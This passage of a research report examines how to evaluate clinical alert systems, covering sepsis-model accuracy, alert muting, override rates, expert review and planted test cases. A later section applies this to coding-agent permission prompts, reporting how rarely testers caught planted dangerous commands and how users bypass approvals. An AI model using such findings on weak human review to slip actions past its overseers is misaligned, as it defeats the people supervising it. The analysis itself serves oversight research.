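At 08:00 the score is just over the threshold, which triggers an alert. A nurse examines the patient and finds nothing wrong. The researchers' method would count this alert as false because sepsis is still nine hours away. The alert also starts the eight-hour clock, which hides the alerts at 11:00 and 14:00. By the time the next alert appears, the patient has lost five hours of possible warning.

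Tuttle and colleagues think muting hid more useful alerts than it would have if early false alerts were spread evenly over all patients, because such alerts are common among people who later develop sepsis. Those patients are often already unwell when they arrive, so they tend to cross the threshold early, and their alerts are then muted for the next eight hours. At Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours after admission reached the threshold, compared with less than 3% later on, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. This timing made the problem worse, because many muting periods would have started on arrival and covered most of the time when sepsis was likely to begin.

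The muting was simulated and the run was silent, so no nurse at Tufts muted an alert or missed a patient because of it. The simulation muted every alert automatically, whereas a nurse might mute only those that seemed false. A nurse who has examined a patient at 08:00 may also watch that patient more closely for the rest of the shift, which a calculation from stored scores cannot include.

The figure of 0.53 is also hard to interpret. An AUC normally doesn't depend on the alert threshold, but this one does because muting begins with an alert. The analyst must also decide how to count the muted hours. Suppose a patient gets a correct alert five hours before sepsis begins. If the calculation counts the next four hourly checks as failures to warn, it penalises the model for not repeating an alert the nurse has already received. A hospital would learn more from the share of sepsis patients whose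 nurse got at least one timely alert, with and without muting.

### Better results elsewhere

The largest study of the second version is much more favourable. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained the model on their own patients. The second version did better than the first at every site.

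| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC per patient | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC per prediction (sepsis within 4 hours) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per patient, at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

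The thresholds are a good reason for local testing. Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch 60% of its sepsis patients, while Michigan needed 14 to catch the same share. Michigan would have caught far fewer with Emory's setting.

False alerts were still a problem at all four sites. When each prediction was counted separately, staff would have needed to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. In simulations by Wong and colleagues, eight-hour muting greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the positive predictive value remained low. They still recommend muting, along with other ways of sorting true alerts from false ones, such as a quick check by the bedside nurse.

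These results leave out some of the patients who most needed a warning. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was.

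That second problem does not affect the study by Dutta and colleagues, who tested a locally trained version in a silent run at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area health system. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 per patient and 0.84 per prediction of sepsis within eight hours. The model also held up much better than its predecessor when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Excluding scores after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUC, but excluding those after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, reduced it to 0.75.

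At the best-balanced threshold, the alert still flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold, however high, at which most alerts were correct.

A different model, Sepsis Watch, also performed well outside the health system where it was developed, in a test that included muting. Duke University developed it in North Carolina and has used it there since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 past visits at four emergency departments of Summa Health in Ohio and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. Their calculation suppressed further predictions about a patient for eight hours after each alert, so a muting rule doesn't have to reduce the AUC to chance.

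The researchers did not run the Ohio test without muting, so they cannot rule out that muting did harm there. They also looked only at the first 36 hours of each visit, counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours, and excluded patients who had sepsis within an hour of arriving. Several of them work at the Duke institute that built the model. The study used old records, so it could not show whether the alerts would have changed anyone's treatment.

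### Counting method, case mix and muting

A hospital may find that a sepsis alert scores 0.62 on its own records after reading a figure of 0.92 in a paper. Before blaming its staff, its data or the vendor, it should find out how much of the gap comes from the counting method, how much from differences in patients and how much from its own changes to the alert. Comparisons that change one of these at a time are the most informative.

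| What changed | What stayed the same | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting per prediction instead of per patient | Model, patients and scores at Tufts | 0.86 → 0.62 |
| Eight-hour muting (simulated) | Model, patients, scores and per-prediction counting at Tufts | 0.62 → 0.53 |
| Intensive care instead of the emergency department | Locally trained model and per-prediction counting at Mass General Brigham | 0.90 → 0.76 |

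At Tufts, the counting method made far more difference than muting, but it doesn't always push the result in the same direction. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) scored a research model in several ways on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Taking each patient's highest score gave about the same AUC as checking every hour, 0.67. But when the researchers compared patients with and without sepsis over similar lengths of time, the highest-score method gave an AUC 0.08 higher.

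A longer stay produces more scores, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few by chance alone. In Berlin, the researchers observed patients without sepsis for longer, so those patients had more chances of a misleading peak. At Tufts, patients without sepsis usually went home quickly, which made the model look better. Two hospitals could therefore use the same method and get errors in opposite directions.

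A "per prediction" AUC can be calculated in several ways. Tuttle and colleagues calculated one for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they always compared patients at the same point in their stay. Pooling all the hours can give a higher AUC, because a model's tendency to give higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely, then counts in its favor. Some of the difference between 0.62 at Tufts and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham may come from this, and some from local training. Separating the two effects would require results for both versions of the model on the same patients with the same method, which nobody has published.

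Case mix has a large effect of its own. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports a study of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. The second version shows a similar pattern in the four-site table above, with a higher AUC at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis is easier to pick out among people with sprained ankles and chest infections than among patients who are all seriously ill.

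A hospital-wide average may also not reflect the model's performance in any one department. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. The overall AUC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. False alerts also varied with age at Tufts, where the model flagged fewer than 1 in 100 sepsis-free patients under 34 and about 32 in 100 of those over 69. A hospital with many elderly patients would get far more false alerts from a threshold that worked well elsewhere, even if its staff used the system exactly as Epic intended.

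The evidence on muting is much thinner, consisting of simulations that measure different things. The Berlin study reports the effect on alarms separately for patients with and without sepsis. At a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis, the model would have produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis, or 11 an hour on a unit with 20 such patients. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut alarms by about three-quarters in both groups, so this kind of muting interrupts staff less often but doesn't help them tell which alarms matter.

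Muting may be a permitted setting or a workaround, as when nurses click a reason they don't mean because it silences the alert until the end of the shift. Both would have the same effect on the patient in the table, and the hospital can estimate that effect the same way.

### Replaying a silent run

The hospital can estimate the effect of its own settings before any nurse sees an alert. It stores the scores from a silent run, then applies its planned threshold, muting rule and recipients to work out which alerts would have been sent, and to whom. It can reuse the same scores to test any number of other combinations.

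1. **Save the scores as the live system produces them.** Recalculating them later from the completed record may include vital signs that nurses entered after the event. For each patient, the hospital also needs the ward, the time sepsis began, and the time of the first order for a blood culture, antibiotics or a lactate test.
2. **Decide what counts as a useful alert before looking at any results.** One possible rule is that the alert must reach somebody at least an hour before sepsis begins and before a clinician has ordered any of those tests or treatments. The definition of sepsis also has to stay fixed. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions.
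3. **Go through each patient's scores in order of time.** When a score reaches the threshold and no muting is in force, record an alert and start the muting clock. While the clock is running, record any further score above the threshold as hidden.
4. **Work out who would have seen each alert, and when.** If the software shows it only when someone opens the chart, as in Houston, the alert's time is the next chart opening in the log. If it goes to a central team, the hospital should use that team's working hours.
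5. **Count what matters to patients and staff.** The main results are the share of sepsis patients with at least one useful alert, the number of false alerts for each useful one, and the number of alerts each recipient would get in a shift. The hospital should calculate them separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care.
6. **Repeat the replay with one setting changed.** Running it with and without muting shows how many useful alerts the muting rule hides. Running it with the developer's recommended threshold shows the effect of the local one.

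The sixth step often leads to a better rule. For the invented patient above, the hospital could let an alert through during the muted period if the score had risen by at least 20 points since the last alert. The score was 27 at 08:00 and 58 at 14:00, so the nurse would get an alert three hours before sepsis began instead of one hour before. The replay would show how many other patients this rule helps and how many false alerts it adds. It could also compare eight hours of muting with four or two.

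The alert threshold affects workload as well as accuracy. In their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan and colleagues give figures for the busiest of the Ohio emergency departments. A threshold of 0.6 on that model's scale would have produced 29 alerts a day and caught 84% of sepsis cases. A threshold of 0.9 would have produced 14 alerts a day but caught only 55% of cases. At 29 alerts a day, a single nurse covering the whole department would receive one about every 50 minutes. Valan and colleagues advise setting the threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing.

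If a hospital tries 30 combinations of settings and picks the best, its result will be partly due to luck. It should choose the settings using the first part of the silent run and report how they perform in the second. Small hospitals may also have too few cases for a precise estimate. Tufts collected 1,049 sepsis cases in eleven weeks, enough to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 3 percentage points. A hospital with 20 cases a month would have 60 after three months, and its estimate could be off by 12 points. It might do better to pool its data with similar hospitals or extend the silent run to a year.

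Replaying a model on past records cannot show how many alerts staff will answer or what they will do for the patient, and accuracy is a poor guide to either. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a children's health system that retested a vendor's model using its own threshold and the actual timing of its alerts, and found it less accurate than the vendor had reported. Treatment still got faster after the two emergency departments introduced the model, along with a rule that an alert should lead the team to meet and discuss the child. The average time to a first dose of fluids fell by about 17 minutes, and the time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, though the antibiotic result was borderline. Deaths fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, but this could have been chance. The study compared periods before and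 after the change, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the team meeting or any other improvements in care.

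## Interpreting override and approval rates

Once an alert is live, a hospital can easily calculate its override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss, because the software stores every response. The rate is usually high. A high rate is sometimes a sign of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in after many alerts that needed no action, and managers often read it that way. But a doctor who considers every alert can have the same override rate as one who dismisses them all unread.

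Most of the evidence comes from medication alerts, which appear when a prescription conflicts with something in the patient's record, such as an allergy or another drug. Fixed rules rather than trained models usually trigger these alerts, but the person reading them has the same problem as with a sepsis alert, and researchers have studied medication alerts for much longer.

### What the log records and leaves out

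At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, an allergy alert halts the drug order. The prescriber either accepts the alert or overrides it and picks a reason from a menu, and the log keeps the drug, the recorded allergy, the response and the reason. Prescribers there overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026).

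The reasons physicians log for overriding alerts explain little. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), followed by "Chart Review: No action" (29.1%). Physicians told the researchers informally that false alerts are so frequent that they often expect them and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default. Reasons can also be missing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and for 37.7% the log contained no reason.

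Sometimes the menu of override reasons omits the true one. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a rule-based sepsis alert at a Pennsylvania hospital. A doctor who thought treatment unnecessary could record a non-infectious cause, recent surgery or a plan for comfort care. There was no option for patients already receiving treatment for sepsis, so anyone analysing the log would find no such cases, even though trainees named existing treatment as one of the main reasons the alert was no use to them.

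The log also doesn't record what a doctor does after the click. A doctor who selects "will monitor" may order the blood test that monitoring requires, or may forget. Van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, questioned whether that preset reason is safe to offer. A hospital can check whether doctors ordered the tests by linking each such override to the patient's later test orders. This takes more work than counting clicks but uses data the hospital already has.

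Override rates can also mislead because they count each alert separately. The Alabama alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11 alerts each. If a clinician sensibly decides that a patient tolerates a particular painkiller, that one decision can appear in the log as a dozen overrides.

The same problem affects the 13% acknowledgement rate for sepsis alerts that Mirugwe reports. Mirugwe credits it to Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, but the main text of that paper, which compares six scores for predicting patient deterioration, does not contain it. The figure appears in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), a summary of a talk by Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health. The rate is for more than 140,000 alerts from Epic's sepsis model there in the first ten months of 2023.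 AgileMD sells a competing tool and supported the webinar (Sepsis Alliance event page, 2024).

Johnson contrasted the 13% with the competing tool, for which nurses completed the required checks on over 90% of patients with high scores. But the 13% is a share of alerts, while the 90% is a share of patients. If software sends eight alerts about one patient and the nurse acknowledges only one, she has acknowledged 12.5% of the alerts but has responded to an alert for 100% of the patients. The Yale nurses may well have ignored every alert for most patients, but the published figure doesn't show whether they did.

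### How the design of an alert changes the rate

People usually quote override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-safety alerts, a range from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed 17 papers. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, in 23 studies from before and after that review. Recent figures tend to fall near the top of this range or above it. Besides the Alabama and Saudi results, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

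A study from a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital shows how much such a rate can depend on the software. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that a rule-based system flagged in 2024, and measured how often each of the system's three alert levels stopped the prescription.

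| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

Override rates differed between alert levels at least partly because the levels gave the same doctors different options. Doctors had no choice about mandatory alerts, and when they got a warning, revising the prescription may have been less trouble than defending it. Some of the difference presumably also reflects how serious or clear-cut the problems were, since the hospital did not assign prescriptions to levels at random. Even so, a hospital could cut its override rate sharply by turning reminders into mandatory alerts, without anyone's judgement improving. It would also block some prescriptions that were right. *The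 Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a trial of a near-mandatory alert against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic, in which some patients got a necessary antibiotic late and some had their warfarin stopped by mistake.

The choice of rules also affects these rates. In April 2024 the Shanghai pharmacists revised the dosage rule for one nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. The system had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the spray's dose, but in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors usually accepted these flags, and over the year the hospital stopped 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the hospital stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May.

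Excluding the nasal spray removes nearly all of that increase. If the hospital stopped 85% of the 3,022 spray prescriptions in May, those account for about 2,580 of the 4,513 prescriptions it stopped that month. That would leave about 1,930 stopped out of roughly 8,130 other flagged prescriptions, or 24%, which is close to the March figure. The doctors seem to have treated everything else much as before, but a manager looking only at the monthly total would have thought they had become much more attentive to alerts.

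Tang and colleagues count 15,410 prescriptions as issued even though doctors had revised them, so a doctor whose prescription was not stopped did not necessarily ignore the alert.

### Why a high override rate proves little by itself

If 4% of alerts are true, as in the per-prediction count at Tufts, a perfect reader dismisses the other 96%. The following table compares that reader with one who dismisses 96% of alerts at random, using an invented batch of 1,000 alerts, 40 of which need action.

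| | Perfect reader | Random reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts dismissed | 960 | 960 |
| Override rate | 96% | 96% |
| True alerts acted on | 40 of 40 | about 2 of 40 |
| Share of dismissals that were correct | 100% | 96% |

In general, with `p` as the share of alerts that are true, `a` as the share of true alerts that staff act on, and `d` as the share of false alerts that they dismiss:

`override rate = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × d`

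A hospital can get the override rate from the log, but it also needs `p` and `d` to calculate `a`, the quantity that matters for patients.

The override rate sets a ceiling on `a`, because staff can't have acted on more true alerts than they accepted. If they override 98.9% of alerts, they accept 1.1%, so if 4% of alerts are true, they have acted on at most 1.1 / 4, or 27.5%, of the true ones. This is a useful quick check when the hospital has a decent estimate of `p` from a silent run. It works less well for medication alerts, because a doctor may respond properly by keeping the prescription and monitoring the patient, which the log records as an override.

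Low override rates need the same suspicion as high ones. If staff override only half of all alerts when 4% are true, they act on at least 46 false alerts for every 100 issued. For sepsis, that could mean many unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics.

A hospital can get a further hint from the log by comparing override rates between groups of alerts where the right answer ought to differ. In Alabama, 70% of the allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before, and in 52% of all alerts the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Those are good candidates for a correct override. A prescriber weighing each alert would presumably be more cautious with the other 30%, where the hospital had no record of the patient taking the drug. Yet prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts for drugs the patient had received before and 98.8% of the others. The rates also differed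 little by severity, at 98.5% for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for the rest.

Masud and colleagues offer two explanations. Most of the alerts may be false, in which case the hospital could perhaps safely suppress between 52% and 70% of them. Or prescribers may override whatever interrupts them out of habit, which researchers call automatism. The flat rates fit automatism better, but they don't rule out the first explanation, because nine in ten alerts concerned a drug related to the recorded allergen, not the allergen itself, and many of those combinations carry little risk even for a new patient. Both explanations could easily be true, since people learn the habit from frequent false alerts.

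An alert that doctors override nine times out of ten can still prevent an error the tenth time. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of alerts shown to doctors as they prescribe, and 58 of them found that prescribing improved. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because most of the studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria and the randomised trials found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Only about ten of the studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

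### Having experts review a sample

Experts can review a sample of overrides to tell good judgement from habit. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, teams of doctors, pharmacists and nurses drew on published guidelines to write criteria for each type of alert. Reviewers then checked the patient's chart to see whether the override met the criteria. For example, they might accept the override of a dose alert if the chart confirmed that the patient had tolerated the dose before.

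Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The rates were highest for allergy alerts, at 63% to 100%, and ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each team wrote its own criteria. If experts approve 80% of overrides at one hospital and 60% at another, that doesn't necessarily mean the first hospital has better doctors.

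The choice of sample also matters. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers assessed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 appropriate (68.2%). The other 158 put patients at added risk of specific harms, including a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases) and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction (34 cases). Even the heaviest overriders were right most of the time, but the figure does not describe the average prescriber in those practices.

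In Shanghai, when a doctor wrote a reason for keeping a prescription, the system sent it to a pharmacist if one was online, and the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond. Pharmacists approved 80% of the 1,089 prescriptions they decided on. In another 295 cases they ran out of time, and the system is designed to let a prescription through when that happens. An organisation that counts these cases as approvals will overstate how many decisions a human reviewed.

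Experts who review only overrides can mistake inattention for good judgement. In the table of 1,000 alerts, 96% of the random reader's dismissals were correct only because 96% of the alerts were false. A hospital could likewise find nearly all of its overrides appropriate even if its staff were hardly reading the alerts.

The remedy is to review some accepted alerts too. Suppose a log holds 10,000 alerts, of which staff overrode 9,500 and accepted 500, and experts review 200 from each group. They find that 6 of the 200 overrides (3%) were wrong and that 120 of the 200 accepted alerts (60%) needed action. Across the whole log, that implies about 285 wrong overrides and 300 accepted alerts that needed action. About 585 alerts therefore needed action, and staff acted on only about 300 of them, or 51%, even though 97% of their overrides were appropriate.

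That estimate is rough because it is based on only six wrong overrides. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. A hospital that wants a firmer answer should review more overrides, concentrating on the types of alert most likely to be serious. The reviewers should not know which alerts staff accepted, because knowing what a colleague did makes it harder to judge the case independently.

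### Planting test cases

The other way is to plant test cases with known right answers among the ordinary ones. If staff see 100 planted alerts that need action and act on 30, then `a` is about 30% for alerts of that kind. No expert has to reconstruct the right answer. Planting also provides enough examples of rare cases, since the evaluator can plant 50 instances of a serious interaction that comes up twice a year in real work.

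In a hospital, the test should use simulated patients so that no real treatment depends on it. In one such simulation, van der Sijs and van Gelder's 2010 study, physicians mostly handled the alerts correctly, but the rules and reasoning behind their responses were often wrong. Someone who is right for the wrong reason may fail on the next case, so it is worth asking participants to explain some of their choices.

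Planted cases have drawbacks that expert review doesn't. They cover only the errors the evaluator thought of. If the evaluator plants too many, staff see true alerts more often than in real work and will probably pay more attention than usual. People who know they are being tested may also be more careful, or less careful if nothing is at stake. Using both methods helps because expert review draws on real decisions with real consequences, and planted cases supply serious errors that a sample of real decisions may not contain.

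### Why clinicians dismiss sepsis alerts

Interviews can show which dismissals staff consider reasonable. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five resident doctors and five nurses at a Chicago hospital that used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The doctors and nurses dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment of the patient, alerts that interrupted urgent care, and alerts about patients who belonged to another team or were already being evaluated for sepsis by their own team.

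An override rate combines all four reasons, even though they call for different responses from the hospital. If an alert reaches the wrong team, the hospital can redirect it. If the team is already evaluating the patient, the alert may be accurate and still useless. Only a dismissal because of a conflicting assessment means that the clinician disagrees with the model's assessment of the patient, and these dismissals are the most worth sending to expert reviewers.

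Some dismissals may be the start of a careful response. The Chicago clinicians could not examine the patient's full chart without closing the alert, and they could not reopen it afterwards. One doctor routinely reviewed the patient independently before responding. If closing the alert counts as a dismissal, the log would misclassify the careful review that the hospital wants.

Clinicians report that alert fatigue is common. Of the 80 trainees in Hijjawi and Ssentongo's survey who knew the sepsis alert, 62.5% said that excessive alerts caused fatigue. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, 75% said that alerts appeared for patients who did not have sepsis, and 69% said that they appeared for patients already on treatment. Some of the repetition was avoidable, because 45% of the 80 did not know how to suppress the alert. The survey dates from March 2022, and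 only 14% of the invited trainees responded. Those with complaints were perhaps the most likely to do so.

These accounts can't show whether responding to an alert helps the patient. The best-known evidence comes from TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins. A 2022 study of it by Adams and colleagues covered five hospitals and, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, more than 590,000 patient encounters. Clinicians could open a TREWS alert and confirm that the patient might have sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. It also reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1),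 after adjustment for differences between the patients. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies that roughly 18% of the comparison group died.

Nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly, although Mirugwe calls the study a trial. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients with textbook symptoms, who are easier to treat, or on shifts with enough nurses, where patients do better for other reasons too. Adjustment removes only the differences that the hospitals recorded. If clinicians instead hurried to the sickest patients first, the study could understate the benefit of responding quickly.

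The study also compared only prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation. Every patient was in a hospital that used TREWS, so it did not compare having the alert with not having it. The result is a good reason not to assume that unanswered alerts in an override log are harmless. It doesn't justify telling staff to confirm every alert within three hours, because rushed confirmations would lack the clinical attention that probably made the original ones useful.

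### Permission prompts in coding agents

The same interpretation applies to coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked the user to approve each command or file change. An approval is the counterpart of an override because both let the work continue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic released the figure while arguing for a product that replaces most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The 97% figure alone doesn't show that, because most commands are routine. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

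Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that users read plans. It is weaker evidence that they don't read prompts, because users can reject a plan over taste but have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

The planted test is much more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Because they should have refused every time, a scarcity of dangerous commands can't explain this result, though it might explain the 97%.

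The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern is consistent with alert fatigue, which few studies of hospital alerts measure so directly. But testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often than those who read each one, so the later rate may be lower partly because it comes from different people. Randomly assigning when each tester saw the dangerous command, and having everyone complete the same number of prompts, would separate the two explanations.

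It is hard to know how well the 13.6% applies to ordinary users. The testers worked in a special environment where a mistake would not have harmed their own files, which probably made them less careful. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Even the testers who had seen the fewest prompts caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session is only a small part of the problem. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, not known what the command did, or trusted the tool.

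A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the approval prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow practically any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes bypassing the prompts as one way users escape approval fatigue. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that remain. If the users most tired of prompts have switched them off, the approval rate among the others could fall while fewer commands overall get any human review.

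Anthropic had drawn a more favourable picture of its users six months earlier, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work between the user's instruction and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic interpreted this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

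That is plausible, and it is a good reason not to assume that oversight ends when users turn on automatic approval. But the change is small enough to leave room for doubt. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten, and they may set longer tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt.

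The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some had got enough help to carry on alone (7%). Interruptions like these show that somebody was following the work, but not whether that person would notice a dangerous command among 200 harmless ones.

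Fewer interventions can also be a good sign, because attentive people correct less when there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The pattern among customers who build their own agents on Claude is more concerning. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, though Anthropic could not see any review outside its own systems.

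Anthropic's two reports are compatible, because people who approve prompts one by one may stop reading them, while people who have turned the prompts off may still monitor the work as a whole. Neither report measures how many dangerous commands people would stop with the prompts off. A company could measure this by planting harmless imitations of such commands in automatically approved sessions and counting how often users interrupt them before they run, or soon enough afterwards to undo them. It should count users who were away from the screen separately, because experienced users often leave an agent running so that they can step away.

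## Observing how caseworkers use risk scores

Logs of alerts and approvals record what people decided but rarely why. In child welfare, researchers have also recorded staff discussing a computer's prediction, and there is a randomised trial to compare with the recordings. American child-protection agencies receive about four million calls a year (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together*). They can't visit every family, so some now give staff a risk score to help them choose which families to visit. According to the think tank FREOPP, the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in March 2026 on the opportunities these tools offer.

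### How a hotline screens reports

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how a large county in the western United States screens reports of child abuse and neglect. A hotline worker takes the call and writes up the allegation. A supervisor sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police and dismisses calls unrelated to abuse or neglect. Most other reports go to a screening team of one supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who have an hour to review as many as four reports. They read the caller's account, the family's earlier contact with the agency and any court records. They then "screen out" the report, which usually ends the matter, or "screen it in" for an informal assessment or a formal investigation. A formal investigation can put a parent on a state registry that bars them from certain jobs.

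The risk score runs from 1 to 20 and usually reflects the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that means removal by order of a judge, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The model in the western county uses 460 facts from existing records, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's history with child-welfare agencies. It does not use the allegation that the team is discussing.

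The team has to decide whether the allegation describes harm, or a substantial risk of imminent harm, as state law defines it. Grimon and Mills give two examples of how this legal decision can differ from what the risk score suggests. The agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and gets a low score. It should not investigate a new allegation that doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, even if the child has a high score because of a long history. The team may also reasonably ask whether another visit would help a family that the agency investigated a month ago.

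An AUC for removal therefore doesn't show how often the score supports the right screening decision. Removal also depends partly on the agency's own decisions, since a court is unlikely to order it for a child whose case nobody has investigated. Agencies tell staff to treat the score as one piece of information among several, so setting it aside is normally part of the intended use rather than a workaround.

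Researchers in this field often start from Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, which argues that police officers, teachers, social workers and other officials who deal directly with the public in effect make policy through their everyday decisions. Rules can't anticipate every case, and these officials have too little time and money to do the job as the rules describe, so they develop routines to get through the work. Their discretion lets them respond to a family's circumstances, but it can also lead them to treat similar families differently. On this account, a new risk score has to fit into staff's existing routines, and even an accurate score may change very little.

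### The morning and afternoon sessions

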